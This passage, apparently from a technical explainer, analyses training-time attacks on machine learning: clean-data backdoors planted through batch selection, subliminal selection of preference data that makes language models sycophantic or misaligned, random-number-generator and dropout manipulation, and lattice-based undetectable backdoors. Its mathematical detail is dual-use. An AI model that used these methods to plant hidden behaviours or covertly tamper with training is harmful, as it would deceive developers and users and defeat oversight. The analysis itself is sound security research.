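| Flag, attacker reads the model | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
| Flag, through a surrogate | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
| White lines, attacker reads the model | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
| White lines, through a surrogate | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |

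The success rate expected by chance is 10 percent, so the flag results are strong evidence that selecting genuine images can plant a backdoor. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 78 and 83 percent, about the same as without an attack. At batch size 32, openly poisoned data lowered clean accuracy more, to 73 percent.

The backdoor is much less reliable than one made from poisoned images. Success rates have a spread of around 20 points between target classes, so an attacker who wants one particular class may get far less than the average. The model also put many triggered images into incorrect classes that the attacker hadn't chosen. With a surrogate and a batch size of 64, it misclassified 78 percent of images carrying the flag but put only 49 percent into the chosen class. Since a tenth of the test images really belong to that class, between 29 and 39 percent of all triggered images got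 an incorrect label other than the chosen one.

The white lines barely worked. Shumailov and colleagues observe that their method controls what the model decides about inputs far from its training data, where it would make mistakes anyway. They suggest that genuine images keep reinforcing the normal task, which protects clean accuracy but also limits the attack. This may explain the difference between the triggers, because a picture with only its top part cleared still looks mostly normal. For the same reason, the single bright pixel that was enough for Gu and colleagues would probably be a poor choice here.

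It isn't clear how many attack batches these results took. The main text describes up to 20 for every 50,000 ordinary examples over ten epochs, then 80 more, for a total of up to 280. The caption of the results table gives 10, after ten epochs of normal training. Shumailov and colleagues mention 90 in one appendix and 95 in another, on poisoning a single image. At batch size 32, 10 batches contain 320 images and 280 contain 8,960. They also report that most models converged after three to five attack batches, so 10 may be enough.

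The attack batches come last in both schedules, so the table gives accuracies for models that had just been attacked. These accuracies don't measure how much of the backdoor would remain after another epoch of training without the attack.

Shumailov and colleagues also report that similar attacks work on language tasks. For the AGNews articles, the trigger was 50 commas. This suits their news classifier, which represents each word or symbol as a list of numbers and averages the lists. In an article of 50 words, 50 added commas would supply half of the average, so the trigger is about as conspicuous as the flag. Genuine articles also contain commas, so a selected batch of them can change the weights that the trigger depends on.

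### How many draws a close match needs

In an appendix, Shumailov and colleagues calculate how many random draws an attacker needs for a match of given accuracy. Suppose first that the gradient is a single number, normally distributed across random batches with standard deviation σ. The poisoned gradient lies 2σ from the mean, and the attacker wants a match to within 0.01σ. The normal density at that point is about 0.054, so one draw succeeds with probability

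q ≈ 0.02 × 0.054 = 0.00108

All n draws miss with probability (1−q)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of at least one match, the attacker needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1−q) ≈ 2,800

If the gradient has two independent coordinates, one batch must match both, which happens with probability q², so the attacker needs about 2.6 million draws. Each further coordinate multiplies the number of draws by roughly 900. The last column below shows how close an attacker can expect to get in every coordinate with the 300 draws used in the experiments, again with 95 percent confidence.

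| Independent coordinates | Draws for a match within 0.01σ | Match from 300 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 | within 0.09σ |
| 2 | 2.6 million | within 0.7σ |
| 3 | 2.4 billion | within 1.2σ |

The appendix's bound for gradients with many coordinates looks too optimistic. It seems to require only that some draw match each coordinate, so one batch could match the first coordinate and a different batch the second. Under that requirement, two coordinates would take about 3,400 draws, and a million would take fewer than 16,000. But the attacker has to send the model a single batch whose gradient is close in all coordinates at once. The coordinates of a real gradient are correlated, which helps, but a network has so many weights that 300 draws can't give a close match in the ordinary sense.

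Larger batches make the search even harder. Increasing the batch size from 32 examples to 128 halves the spread of the batch gradient, so a target that was 2σ from the mean is now 4σ away. Matching it to the same absolute accuracy takes about 560,000 draws instead of 2,800. This is consistent with the decline from 91 to 69 percent when the attacker could read the model. The surrogate results show no such decline, but their spreads of around 20 points would make one hard to see.

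Research on data forging, a different attack, supports the view that these matches are rough. A forger trains a model on data it shouldn't have used, then tries to produce a false training record that lists other data. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of search, sampling many genuine batches and keeping the one whose update was closest to the target. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error in the resulting weights was at least 10,000 times the largest hardware error the researchers observed at standard precision. Large gradients were especially hard to match.

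Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that this difficulty is general. Under mild conditions, the volume of the set of examples whose gradient matches a target to within ε is at most of order

ε^((d−r)/2)

where d is the number of values in an example and r counts the directions in which changing the example has little effect on the gradient. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the bound ten billion times. Random sampling therefore has almost no chance of finding a close match.

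### Why a rough match can be enough

A forger has to satisfy a verifier who recomputes each update. The owner of a backdoor only has to push the model in a useful direction. Let ĝ be the gradient of the poisoned batch and g that of the genuine batch the model trains on. For a small step, the loss on the poisoned batch changes as

L̂(X̂, θ − ηg) ≈ L̂(X̂, θ) − η ĝ·g

When the product ĝ·g is positive, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and training on the batch makes the model slightly better at the attacker's rule, even if the individual coordinates match badly. Because ĝ·g is a single number for each batch, looking for a high value is a one-dimensional search. If ĝ·g is normally distributed across batches, the best of 300 draws will be nearly three standard deviations above the average.

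The errors also tend to cancel. Over ten attack batches, the part of the update that always points in the attacker's intended direction grows tenfold, while independent random errors grow only about threefold. Shumailov and colleagues found that the network learned the poison over a few batches even when the matches were poor.

Their objective isn't ideal for this purpose. Expanding the squared distance gives

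‖ĝ − g‖² = ‖ĝ‖² − 2ĝ·g + ‖g‖²

The term ‖ĝ‖² is the same for all 300 candidates, so the search favours a high ĝ·g and a small ‖g‖. If no candidate's gradient points clearly in the direction of ĝ, the search may select a batch with a tiny gradient that hardly changes the model. An attacker could instead look for the highest ĝ·g, but this risks larger side effects on ordinary accuracy.

### Later attacks with clean data

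Two of the original researchers joined a follow-up, *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the random search with gradient descent. The attack has the same objective but uses AugMix, a form of augmentation that blends a picture with several distorted copies of itself. The blending proportions are continuous, so the attacker can adjust them until the batch's gradient approaches the poisoned one. The researchers report that it worked significantly better than the 2021 attack on CIFAR-10 and that, to their knowledge, it is the second backdoor attack to use clean data and clean labels. "Clean" has a looser meaning here, because the pictures do change, although honest augmentation could have produced each of them. The attacker also needs control of the augmentation code.

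The related attack *Sleeper Agent* (2021) plants a backdoor using altered training images that don't visibly contain the trigger. It draws on a separate line of work on gradient matching. *BadSampler* (2024), also related, corrupts the way participants in federated learning, where each trains on its own data, pick their batches. It uses no poisoned data, but it aims to cause general damage rather than plant a backdoor.

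The most striking recent results come from language models and involve selection alone. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, worked with preference data, in which each item has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. Developers use such data to teach a model which answers people like better. The attacker writes a system prompt s, an instruction such as "always respond in Spanish", and gives each item the score

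Δ(s) = (log Pr[r⁺|p,s] − log Pr[r⁻|p,s]) − (log Pr[r⁺|p] − log Pr[r⁻|p])

The score measures how much the instruction strengthens a model's existing preference for r⁺. If the difference in log probabilities is 1.0 without the instruction and 1.2 with it, the item scores 0.2. The attacker keeps only the highest-scoring fraction. Models trained on this subset behaved as though they had received the instruction, although it never appeared in training. Aden-Ali and colleagues used this method to make models favor a particular animal, answer in a foreign language and adopt the persona of an evil ruler.

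In lecture notes that share the paper's title, Syla and Li (2026) add that the researchers first filtered out examples directly related to the target behaviour, and used only English data when the target was another language. Their explanation resembles the one for rough gradient matches. Each item correlates very slightly with the behaviour, and selection keeps the items whose correlation is positive. Suppose each selected item pushes the model by 0.02 in the wanted direction and by a random amount of about 1 in some unrelated direction. Over 25,000 items, the wanted pushes add up to 500, while the random ones typically add up to about 158. Someone reading the items one at a time would see nothing wrong with them.

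*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms the effect with 25,000 pairs selected from 740,000, using a language model with a billion weights to compute the scores. Training on the selected pairs made models more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the target, than training on a random subset did. This comparison rules out the smaller dataset as the cause.

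This kind of selection is easier to carry out than the attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker scores each item once, before training begins, and never needs to see the model during training. The scoring model can belong to a different family from the model later trained on the data. But the attacker in the 25,000-pair experiment had to discard almost 97 percent of the dataset, and a trainer who knows the original dataset would notice that.

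These traits aren't backdoors, because they appear in response to ordinary prompts, without a trigger. The system prompt used for scoring could also describe a conditional behaviour, such as answering in Spanish only after a certain phrase. Whether selection could install such a behaviour is an open question. The 13 cents suggest one obstacle, since the attacker has little to select if the phrase never occurs in the genuine data.

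## Controlling the random number generator and the choices it feeds

Besides the shuffle, the same generator often supplies the initial weights and determines which neurons to switch off temporarily during training and how far to shift or distort each picture.

### From a seed to a training run

A PRNG stores a number, its state, and keeps applying a fixed formula to it. One common family uses

Xₙ₊₁ = (aXₙ + c) mod m

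where "mod m" means the remainder after dividing by m. A toy version with a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, started from the seed 7, produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on. Dividing by 16 turns these into numbers between 0 and 1, and the training code uses them up in the order it needs them:

- **Initial weight.** A standard formula turns two uniform numbers into one draw from a normal distribution: z = √(−2 ln u₀) · cos(2πu₁). The first two numbers, 0.375 and 0.0625, give z = 1.29. For a neuron with 50 inputs, a usual standard deviation is √(2/50) = 0.2, so the weight starts at 0.26.
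- **Shuffle.** Applications A, B and C receive the next three numbers, 8, 11 and 10. Sorting by those numbers gives the order A, C, B.
- **Dropout.** The next two numbers are 0.31 and 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first neuron is switched off for this step and the second stays on.
- **Image change.** The next number is 0.94, which is above 0.5, so the picture isn't flipped.

Starting from 6 instead of 7 makes the initial weight −0.47 and changes what follows. Real generators have much larger states. PCG64, the default in the numerical library NumPy, has a 128-bit state and scrambles it before each output, but its seed still determines the whole sequence.

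### Choosing, biasing and replacing

An attacker who controls only the seed can choose only among the sequences the generator produces. Suppose Snoogle trains the loan classifier with 1,000 seeds and delivers the least accurate classifier. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed, the worst of 1,000 runs is about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. With an illustrative standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, that is a loss of about 0.65 points. Trying every 32-bit seed would take 4.3 billion training runs and lower accuracy by only about 6.3 standard deviations, or 1.3 points.

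An attacker who controls only the seed cannot choose the shuffle freely. A 32-bit seed can produce at most 4.3 billion orders, whereas the number of ways to order 50,000 examples has 213,237 digits. By searching all the seeds, an attacker could probably find one that puts two particular examples first, in a chosen order, but the chance of finding one that does this for three particular examples is about 1 in 29,000.

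Seed selection works better against individual decisions, because models trained with different seeds can disagree on many of them. Suppose one in ten honestly trained models would approve a borderline application. An attacker who trains 22 models then has a 90 percent chance that at least one approves it. To find a model that approves three unrelated applications of this kind, the attacker would have to train about 1,000. The attacker has to know the applications before picking the model, so this isn't a backdoor, but inspecting the chosen run would reveal no tampering because it is an ordinary training run.

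Biasing the generator means changing its formula so that some outputs come up more often than they should. The altered code normally has no information about whether a number will be used for a shuffle or a weight, so it can slightly distort every use but can't produce a chosen shuffle order.

An attacker who replaces the random number generator's output has far more control than one who only chooses its seed. Freely choosing the order of 50,000 training examples gives about 708,000 bits of choice in each epoch, compared with 32 bits for the whole run when choosing a seed. You, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated output replacement on finished language models in *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense*. These models pick each token by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and looking up the token whose interval contains it. By returning numbers from the intervals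 of the tokens they wanted, the researchers forced GPT-2 to produce their chosen text in 538 of 540 trials.

### Rearranged initial weights

*On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (Grosse, Trost and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who changes only the positions of the initial weights. The attacker tries to make ReLU neurons dead before training begins, so that they output zero for every input.

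Take two layers of two neurons each, with positive inputs such as pixel brightnesses. Each row below holds the weights of one neuron:

first layer: (−0.3, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.4)

second layer: (0.4, −0.2) and (0.1, −0.3)

For the input (1, 0.5), the first layer's sums are −0.4 and 0.3, so its outputs are 0 and 0.3. The second layer's sums are −0.06 and −0.09, so both of its outputs are 0. The same happens for every positive input. The attacker put the first layer's negative weights into one neuron, and put the second layer's negative weights on the connections from the other neuron, which is still active. Because both neurons in the second layer are dead, the first layer can't learn either.

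An untampered draw could contain the same numbers in other positions. In a layer this small, one in six random arrangements separates them this way. In the first layer of the network that Grosse and colleagues used for handwritten digits, which has 784 inputs and 392 neurons, the chance of such a separation is about one in 10⁹²⁵⁰⁰. Searching over seeds would not find such an arrangement, so the attacker has to tamper with the initialisation code or replace the generator's output.

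A network that learns nothing would arouse suspicion, so they tried two weaker versions. The "soft knockout" separates a smaller share of the weights. It gave them little control, because fully connected networks either failed completely or eventually reached normal accuracy. The "shift" attack blocks everything and moves the second layer slightly out of line, so a chosen number of neurons stays active. Ten to twelve active neurons were enough to learn the simpler tasks normally, while four or eight left the network mediocre. Across 50 random seeds, the attacks typically held accuracy to around 50 percent. Normal training reached more than 98 percent on handwritten digits, more than 90 percent on pictures of clothing and 65 percent on CIFAR-10.

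The attack requires no training data, and it leaves the mean, spread and histogram of each layer's weights unchanged. The loss also looks fairly normal. To judge whether victims would find the cause, Grosse and colleagues studied 115 questions about failing networks on programming help sites. In most answers, people blamed a bug, the data or the choice of model. Only four answers could have exposed the attack, and three of those concerned networks that weren't learning at all or whose loss was growing wildly. But someone who suspected the initial weights could find the shift attack quickly by averaging each neuron's weights separately, because half the neurons in an affected layer would have only negative weights.

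This is an availability attack, and a backdoor in the initial weights needs a different, cryptographic construction. Li and colleagues later applied the same rearrangement, the soft knockout, to their own copy of a model to design some of their poisoned images.

### Chosen dropout masks

Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's neurons at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too much on any one of them. With a rate of 0.5, about half the outputs become zero and the others double. After training, all the neurons are active.

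In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) let the attacker choose which outputs to drop, provided it dropped the usual number and left the rest with their correct values. Always dropping the first half of each batch lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 82.8 to 79.4 percent. Dropping the largest outputs at every step lowered it to 10.5 percent, about the level of random guessing, because those outputs carry most of what distinguishes one class from another.

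Two further attacks each target a single class. "Sample dropping" removes every output for examples of that class, so the later layers learn almost nothing about it. "Neuron separation" reserves a tenth of the neurons and trains them on only a handful of examples, all from the target class. These neurons learn to push towards that class whatever the input, and they do so for every picture once dropout ends. The table shows results on CIFAR-100, in percent. Recall is the share of target-class examples that the model recognises, and precision is the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

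| Attack | Overall accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| Largest outputs dropped | 1.0 | – | – |
| Sample dropping | 59.7 | 0.0 | undefined |
| Neuron separation | 61.2 | 98.0 | 47.1 |

If the target class were "approve", a precision of 47 percent would mean that more than half of the approved applicants defaulted, even though overall accuracy looked normal. Showing the separated neurons ten pictures in a single early epoch was enough to lower precision on CIFAR-10 by about 20 points.

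The neuron-separation figures come from the best of five attacked runs, while the other rows are averages. Reporting the best run is reasonable for an attacker who can retrain and choose among the results, but it overstates what one attempt achieves. On handwritten digits, the default attack lowered precision by only 2.3 points. Yuan and colleagues carried out these attacks by rewriting the dropout layer, which had access to the neurons' outputs and, where necessary, the labels. They leave open whether an attacker who controls only the random number generator could do the same. That attacker would have to know which numbers were about to become a dropout mask and what the network was computing at that moment.

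Yuan and colleagues argue that a dishonest cloud provider could blame chance, since fair dropout could in principle have made the same choices. But in a layer of 500 neurons, fair dropout at a rate of 0.5 removes every output for a given example with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. The excuse works only if nobody has recorded the dropout masks, and Yuan and colleagues note that recording them takes substantial resources.

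### Chosen image changes

None of the attacks described so far in this section plants a trigger. Rance and colleagues planted one by choosing the random settings of image augmentation. Only one of their three attacks relies on random settings alone. Another relabels the pictures it has transformed, and the third trains an image generator to insert the trigger, so both are data poisoning carried out inside the augmentation code.

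The attack that relies on random settings is the AugMix version of gradient matching. In the experiment, each picture's blend had 21 adjustable proportions, or 2,688 for a batch of 128, and the attacker tuned them for 200 steps. After ten honest epochs, ten tuned batches produced trigger accuracies of 84.7, 89.9 and 95.8 percent for batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128. Selecting unaltered pictures through a surrogate reached at most 68 percent with the same trigger. Larger batches help here because each additional picture gives the attacker 21 more proportions to adjust.

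Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 4.3 to 4.7 points, which a careful trainer might notice. The tuning also takes noticeable time and would be visible to anyone who read the code. It requires a surrogate model and a record of earlier batches, which an ordinary augmentation routine doesn't need.

### A false certificate of robustness

Random numbers also matter after training. Suppose the bank, worried about profile cleaning, asks an auditor to certify that small edits to an application can't change the decision. Randomised smoothing is a standard way to do this. The auditor adds normally distributed noise to the input thousands of times and records how often each answer comes up. If p is the share of the most common answer, and all others together make up the rest, the answer is certified for every edit smaller than

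R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(p) converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, a share of 84 percent gives R = 0.25, and a share of 97.7 percent gives R = 0.5. Noise that explores the neighbourhood badly can make the answer look more stable than it is, and so inflate R.

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) produced such noise by altering PCG64. NumPy turns each 64-bit output into a normal draw by cutting the bell curve into horizontal slices of equal area. Eight bits choose a slice, one bit sets the sign and the remaining 55 set the position within the slice. One of their attacks changes only the sign bit, turning some negative numbers positive, so more of the noise is positive than negative. Another shifts the eight slice bits, which moves the noise closer to zero.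 The attacker can make either change at every opportunity or only occasionally.

They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with each version. The last column shows how many of 1,000 streams, each a million bits long, passed the simplest of NIST's statistical tests, which compares the numbers of zeros and ones. A good generator should pass at least 980 times.

| Change to the generator | Largest inflation of R | Pictures with R more than doubled | Streams passing |
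|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 991 |
| Sign bit, every time | 81-fold | 18% | 0 |
| Sign bit, now and then | 18-fold | 5% | 299 |
| Slice bits, every time | 41-fold | 16% | 0 |
| Slice bits, now and then | 6-fold | 4% | 309 |

The 81-fold figure is the extreme case for a single picture, under a setting that the tests detect easily. The subtler versions are more worrying because the tests missed them until the streams were longer than about 100,000 bits, and NIST's recommended minimum for these tests is only 100. However, they affected fewer pictures, and between a fifth and a third of the pictures received a smaller radius instead of a larger one. An inflated certificate still matters where it occurs. Dahiya and colleagues cite earlier research in which searching out to twice the true radius found a successful adversarial example 53 percent of the time on a large image dataset.

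### What the common frameworks do

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examined 13 frameworks and libraries and found no common policy on generators or seeds. The table gives the defaults for some of them.

| Software | Default generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on the CPU, Philox on the GPU | The operating system's randomness |
| TensorFlow | Philox | The operating system's randomness |
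| JAX | ThreeFry | The user has to supply one |
| Keras | That of the underlying framework | The fixed text "global_seed" |
| TF.Keras | TensorFlow's | A number from 1 to 1 billion |
| NumPy | PCG64 | The operating system's randomness |
| TensorFlow Privacy (noise for pooled updates) | TensorFlow's | System time |

(On Windows, PyTorch may use the system time instead. The paper's text limits this to 32-bit versions, while its table lists Windows in general.)

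A fixed or guessable seed lets an outsider predict the initial weights, batches and dropout masks, though it doesn't let them change anything. A data supplier that could predict the shuffle would know which of its examples would come last in training.

Predictable seeds do the most direct harm in differential privacy, a method that adds noise to gradients so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. Anyone who can reconstruct the noise can subtract it. Prabhu and colleagues describe how this could happen in TensorFlow Federated, which trains on data held by many participants. The noise seed comes from the server's clock and increases in a fixed way each round. A participant who can guess the starting time to within ten seconds has only 10 million seeds to try, at microsecond precision. Only two differential privacy libraries offered a cryptographically secure source,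 and one, Opacus, leaves it off by default because it is slow.

Their taxonomy sorts attacks by which component the adversary compromises: the source of the seed, a library that the framework depends on, or the framework itself. In each case, the adversary may exploit an existing weakness or tamper with the software supply chain. They rate control of the seed as a threat to performance, privacy and fairness. They list backdoors and false robustness results as threats only when the adversary controls a library or the framework, which is consistent with how little an adversary can do by controlling the seed alone.

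They also built a defence, RNGGUARD, and tested it on PyTorch. It searches the source code for every function that depends on random numbers, then replaces the insecure ones while the program runs. In static mode it supplies properly seeded generators, and cryptographically secure ones for differential privacy. In dynamic mode it also runs statistical tests on the numbers. The table shows how long a small image classifier takes to train for one epoch.

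| | Ordinary training | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Without RNGGUARD | 15 s | 55 s |
| Static mode | 22 s | 16.5% slower |
| Dynamic mode | 132 s | 571 s |
| Dynamic, testing alongside training | – | 374 s |
| Dynamic, also testing only every tenth sequence | – | 108 s |

(The paper elsewhere puts the overhead of dynamic mode with differential privacy at 650 percent, but 571 seconds is more than ten times 55.)

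Static mode adds little enough overhead for regular use and removes the weak seeds. Dynamic mode is harder to recommend. It tests 100 numbers at a time and warns when a result would occur by chance in less than 1% of tests, so even a sound generator would trigger false alarms throughout a long run. It did catch an initialisation function that returned uniformly distributed weights instead of normally distributed ones. But its test for continuous distributions compares values and ignores their positions, so that test alone could not detect the rearrangement by Grosse and colleagues, which keeps every value.

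### Random-looking, unpredictable and honestly chosen

A statistical test checks whether numbers look like draws from the right distribution. Cryptographic security is stronger and requires that, without the seed, no efficient method can predict the output or tell it from true randomness. PCG64 passes NIST's tests but doesn't meet this requirement. Dahiya and colleagues call it cryptographically secure, but Prabhu and colleagues correctly say that NumPy's generators are not. The Mersenne Twister is also predictable, since anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs can recover its entire state. Prabhu and colleagues ran a differential privacy auditing tool on both secure and insecure generators, and it reported about the same number of violations for each.

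An attacker can corrupt training even when the random number generator is secure, by tampering with the conversion of its raw bits into shuffles, masks or draws from a normal distribution. The attacker can also replace the function that calls the generator, in which case, as You and colleagues observe, the strength of the algorithm is irrelevant.

A generator that no one has tampered with can also fail a statistical test. In experiments by Dahiya and colleagues, unaltered PCG64 failed one test of normality on 100,000 samples. A researcher who publishes a fixed seed so that others can repeat an experiment also makes every number predictable, without any bad intent.

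Judging whether someone chose the numbers honestly requires knowing where they came from. In the early 2000s the US National Security Agency pushed to include a generator called Dual EC in an official standard, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its cryptography libraries. Researchers voiced doubts by 2005, but the generator still had official approval when documents leaked in 2013 revealed a covert programme to weaken encryption standards.

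Snoogle can influence the model by choosing the seed, without tampering with the generator. It could run a cryptographically secure generator with 1,000 seeds and keep the seed whose model suits it best. The numbers would still pass the usual tests, and no outsider could have predicted them. The bank can rule this out only by controlling how the seed is drawn, for example by contributing to it after Snoogle has committed to its own part.

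## Hiding a provable backdoor in random initial weights

Averaging each neuron's weights separately reveals the rearrangement in Grosse and colleagues' initial weights. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to draw initial weights that contain a backdoor and still pass every efficient test. The backdoor stays hidden even if the dishonest trainer gives the bank every random number it used. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie much of the newest cryptography, have no efficient solution.

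### A first layer that stays random

The construction applies to random Fourier features, a simple type of network that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It has one hidden layer of m neurons. Each neuron has a random weight for every one of the n numbers in the input, and a random offset b between 0 and 1. For an input x, it outputs

φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g is the neuron's list of weights, and g·x is the sum of the input values after multiplying each by its weight. The weights in g come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training never changes them. Training only sets the weights w₁ to w_m of the output layer, which combines the neurons' outputs into a decision:

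h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x))

Although most of the network is random, a wide enough one closely approximates an established method that compares each input with the training examples.

Suppose Snoogle builds the loan classifier this way. To plant a backdoor, it only has to tamper with the draw of the first-layer weights.

### Half a turn of the cosine

A cosine repeats after a full turn, so a neuron's output stays the same if g·x grows by 1, 2 or any other whole number. If g·x grows by a whole number plus a half, the output changes sign. Snoogle therefore picks a secret list of numbers s and draws every neuron's weights so that g·s is very close to k + ½ for some whole number k. After it adds s to an application, the neuron outputs

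cos(2π(g·(x + s) + b)) = cos(2π(g·x + b) + 2πk + π) = −cos(2π(g·x + b))

For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the output is cos(36°), or 0.81. If g·s is 3.5, adding s raises 0.1 to 3.6. That is three full turns plus 216°, so the output is −0.81. The value of k can differ from neuron to neuron because full turns don't change the output.

All the neurons change sign, so their weighted sum does too, whatever the output weights are. The bank therefore can't protect itself by insisting on a special way of training the output layer, even one that certifies robustness for linear classifiers. The backdoor key is s, and Activate adds it to the input. Because g·s is very close to k + ½ but not equal to it, the flip can fail for an application whose score is almost exactly zero, but an ordinary search for adversarial examples would find a change that flips those.

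The MIT lecture notes by Choi and Wu present a different version in which g·s is close to a whole number. Adding s then shifts each cosine by full periods, so φ(x + s) = φ(x) and h(x + s) = h(x). This achieves Goal C, a collision between two distant inputs, whereas the original paper achieves Goal B. Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture in the same course two days later, also describes the 2022 backdoor in terms of collisions. The difference matters to Snoogle because profile cleaning requires flipping the decision, and a collision leaves it unchanged.

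### Why the tampering is hard to see

Each neuron's weights are a point in n-dimensional space. Honestly generated weights form a round cloud, while Snoogle's lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to s, because g·s is always near ±0.5, ±1.5, ±2.5 and so on. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

The layers are close together. The hardness proof requires s to have length at least 2√n, which is 20 for n = 100. At that length, neighbouring layers are 1/20 = 0.05 apart. The cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so about 80 layers fit within two standard deviations of the centre. With so many thin layers, the mean and variance along s are almost exactly what they would be without layers, so defences that look for a direction with unusual variance find nothing.

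An examiner who knew s could compute g·s for every neuron and see the pattern immediately. Without s, the examiner would have to guess its direction, and a guess three degrees off is useless. At that angle each layer spreads out over 0.052, slightly more than the gap between layers, and the pattern fades to less than one part in a billion. The probability that a random direction in 100 dimensions falls within three degrees of s is below 10⁻¹²⁰. The examiner can't improve a guess step by step either, because a near miss looks the same as a random guess.

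A cleverer method might still exist, and the argument against one relies on a problem about lattices. A lattice is the set of all points reached by adding whole-number multiples of given vectors. In the plane it looks like a regular grid. Finding its shortest vectors is easy in two dimensions, but no one knows an efficient method for hundreds of dimensions, even with a quantum computer.

For every lattice there are vectors v whose product v·p with each lattice point p is a whole number. Points scattered tightly around the lattice therefore form layers, or pancakes, at right angles to v. The shorter v is, the further apart the layers are, and the more scatter there can be while they stay distinct. Detecting layers in noisy points thus reveals something about short vectors. In 2021, Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang used this connection to prove that anyone who could efficiently tell pancakes from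 a normal cloud could also, with a quantum computer, find approximately short vectors in any lattice.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the bank had an examiner that could recognise backdoored networks, the examiner could also be used to solve lattice problems. Anyone with a set of points of unknown origin could use them as a first layer, train the output layer honestly, and give the network to the examiner, whose verdict would reveal whether the points were pancakes. The argument assumes that, for at least one of two lattice problems, no efficient quantum algorithm works in every case. The problems are estimating the length of the shortest vector in a lattice and finding n short vectors that point in independent directions.

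A key that changes every number in an application would be conspicuous. To make the key smaller, Goldwasser and colleagues build the pancakes in fewer dimensions, place those coordinates at random positions among the n inputs, and fill the remaining positions with ordinary normal weights. The key then changes only n^(1/c) of the inputs and has length 2n^(1/(2c)), where c is any whole number Snoogle chooses. With 10,000 inputs and c = 2, it changes 100 of them and has length 20. With c = 4, it changes only 10 and has length 6.3, but the proof then depends on a lattice problem in 10 dimensions. Such a problem is easy to solve, so the proof would guarantee nothing for an input of this size.

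### A version with ReLU neurons

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a backdoor for a network of ReLU neurons. Given an input x, a neuron with weights g outputs g·x if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network approves the application if its neurons' average output exceeds a threshold. When the weights are sampled honestly and x has length 1, g·x has a standard deviation of 1 across neurons, and the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

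The adversary makes the weights vary slightly too much in one secret direction ν, which has length 1 and involves only a few inputs, so that the variance of g·ν is 1 + θ instead of 1. Adding a multiple of ν to the input spreads out the neurons' sums, and since ReLUs discard the negative sums, the average output rises. Because this method can only raise the output, Snoogle could turn rejections into approvals, which is enough for profile cleaning, but not approvals into rejections.

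Detecting the extra variance is a problem known as sparse PCA, and its hardness follows from a conjecture about hidden cliques. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people know each other. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have about 20 members. Suppose someone then secretly introduces 40 of the people to one another. An exhaustive search would eventually find them, but no one knows an efficient method when the hidden group is much smaller than the square root of the population, here 100.

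The ReLU key gives its holder little extra power. With θ = 1, adding ν to an input that is at right angles to ν raises the average from 0.40 to 0.69. But adding any other vector of length 1 at right angles to the input raises it to 0.56, even in an honest network. A threshold that separates ordinary applicants has to be near 0.40, so both changes lead to approval. Goldwasser and colleagues presented this version as an illustration and did not try to optimise it.

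### Outsiders can do better than the key's holder

The cosine backdoor has a similar weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether outsiders could produce equally good adversarial examples without the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that they can. They measure the holder's advantage by the backdoor strength, which for collisions is

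strength = (smallest output difference an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output difference the holder gets)

The outsider may study all the weights and choose both inputs, while the holder has to create a collision for any given input. If the model's outputs differ by 0.5 for the outsider's best pair of inputs and by 0.001 for the holder's worst pair, the strength is 0.5/0.001, or 500. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength of the 2022 lattice-based construction below one, which means an efficient outsider can find a pair with a smaller output difference than the holder's worst pair. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

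A rough calculation for the flipping version supports this. If an outsider adds a random vector of length 1 to an application, g·x changes by a different amount in each neuron, typically about one full turn. The correlation between the old and new outputs is e^(−2π²), or about 3 in a billion. The new score is therefore almost unrelated to the old one, so about half of these attempts should flip the decision. The outsider's change is also less than half as long as the key, which always has a length of more than 2. The key holder still has an advantage, because the key reverses the score's sign without shrinking it, while a random change usually leaves the score close to zero.

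This correction does not affect the proof of undetectability, but it undermines the claim that the key needs much smaller changes than accidental weak spots do. The geometric argument for that claim only shows that a weak spot lies within a distance of about √n, and the nearest one may be much closer.

### Choosing the secret before the weights

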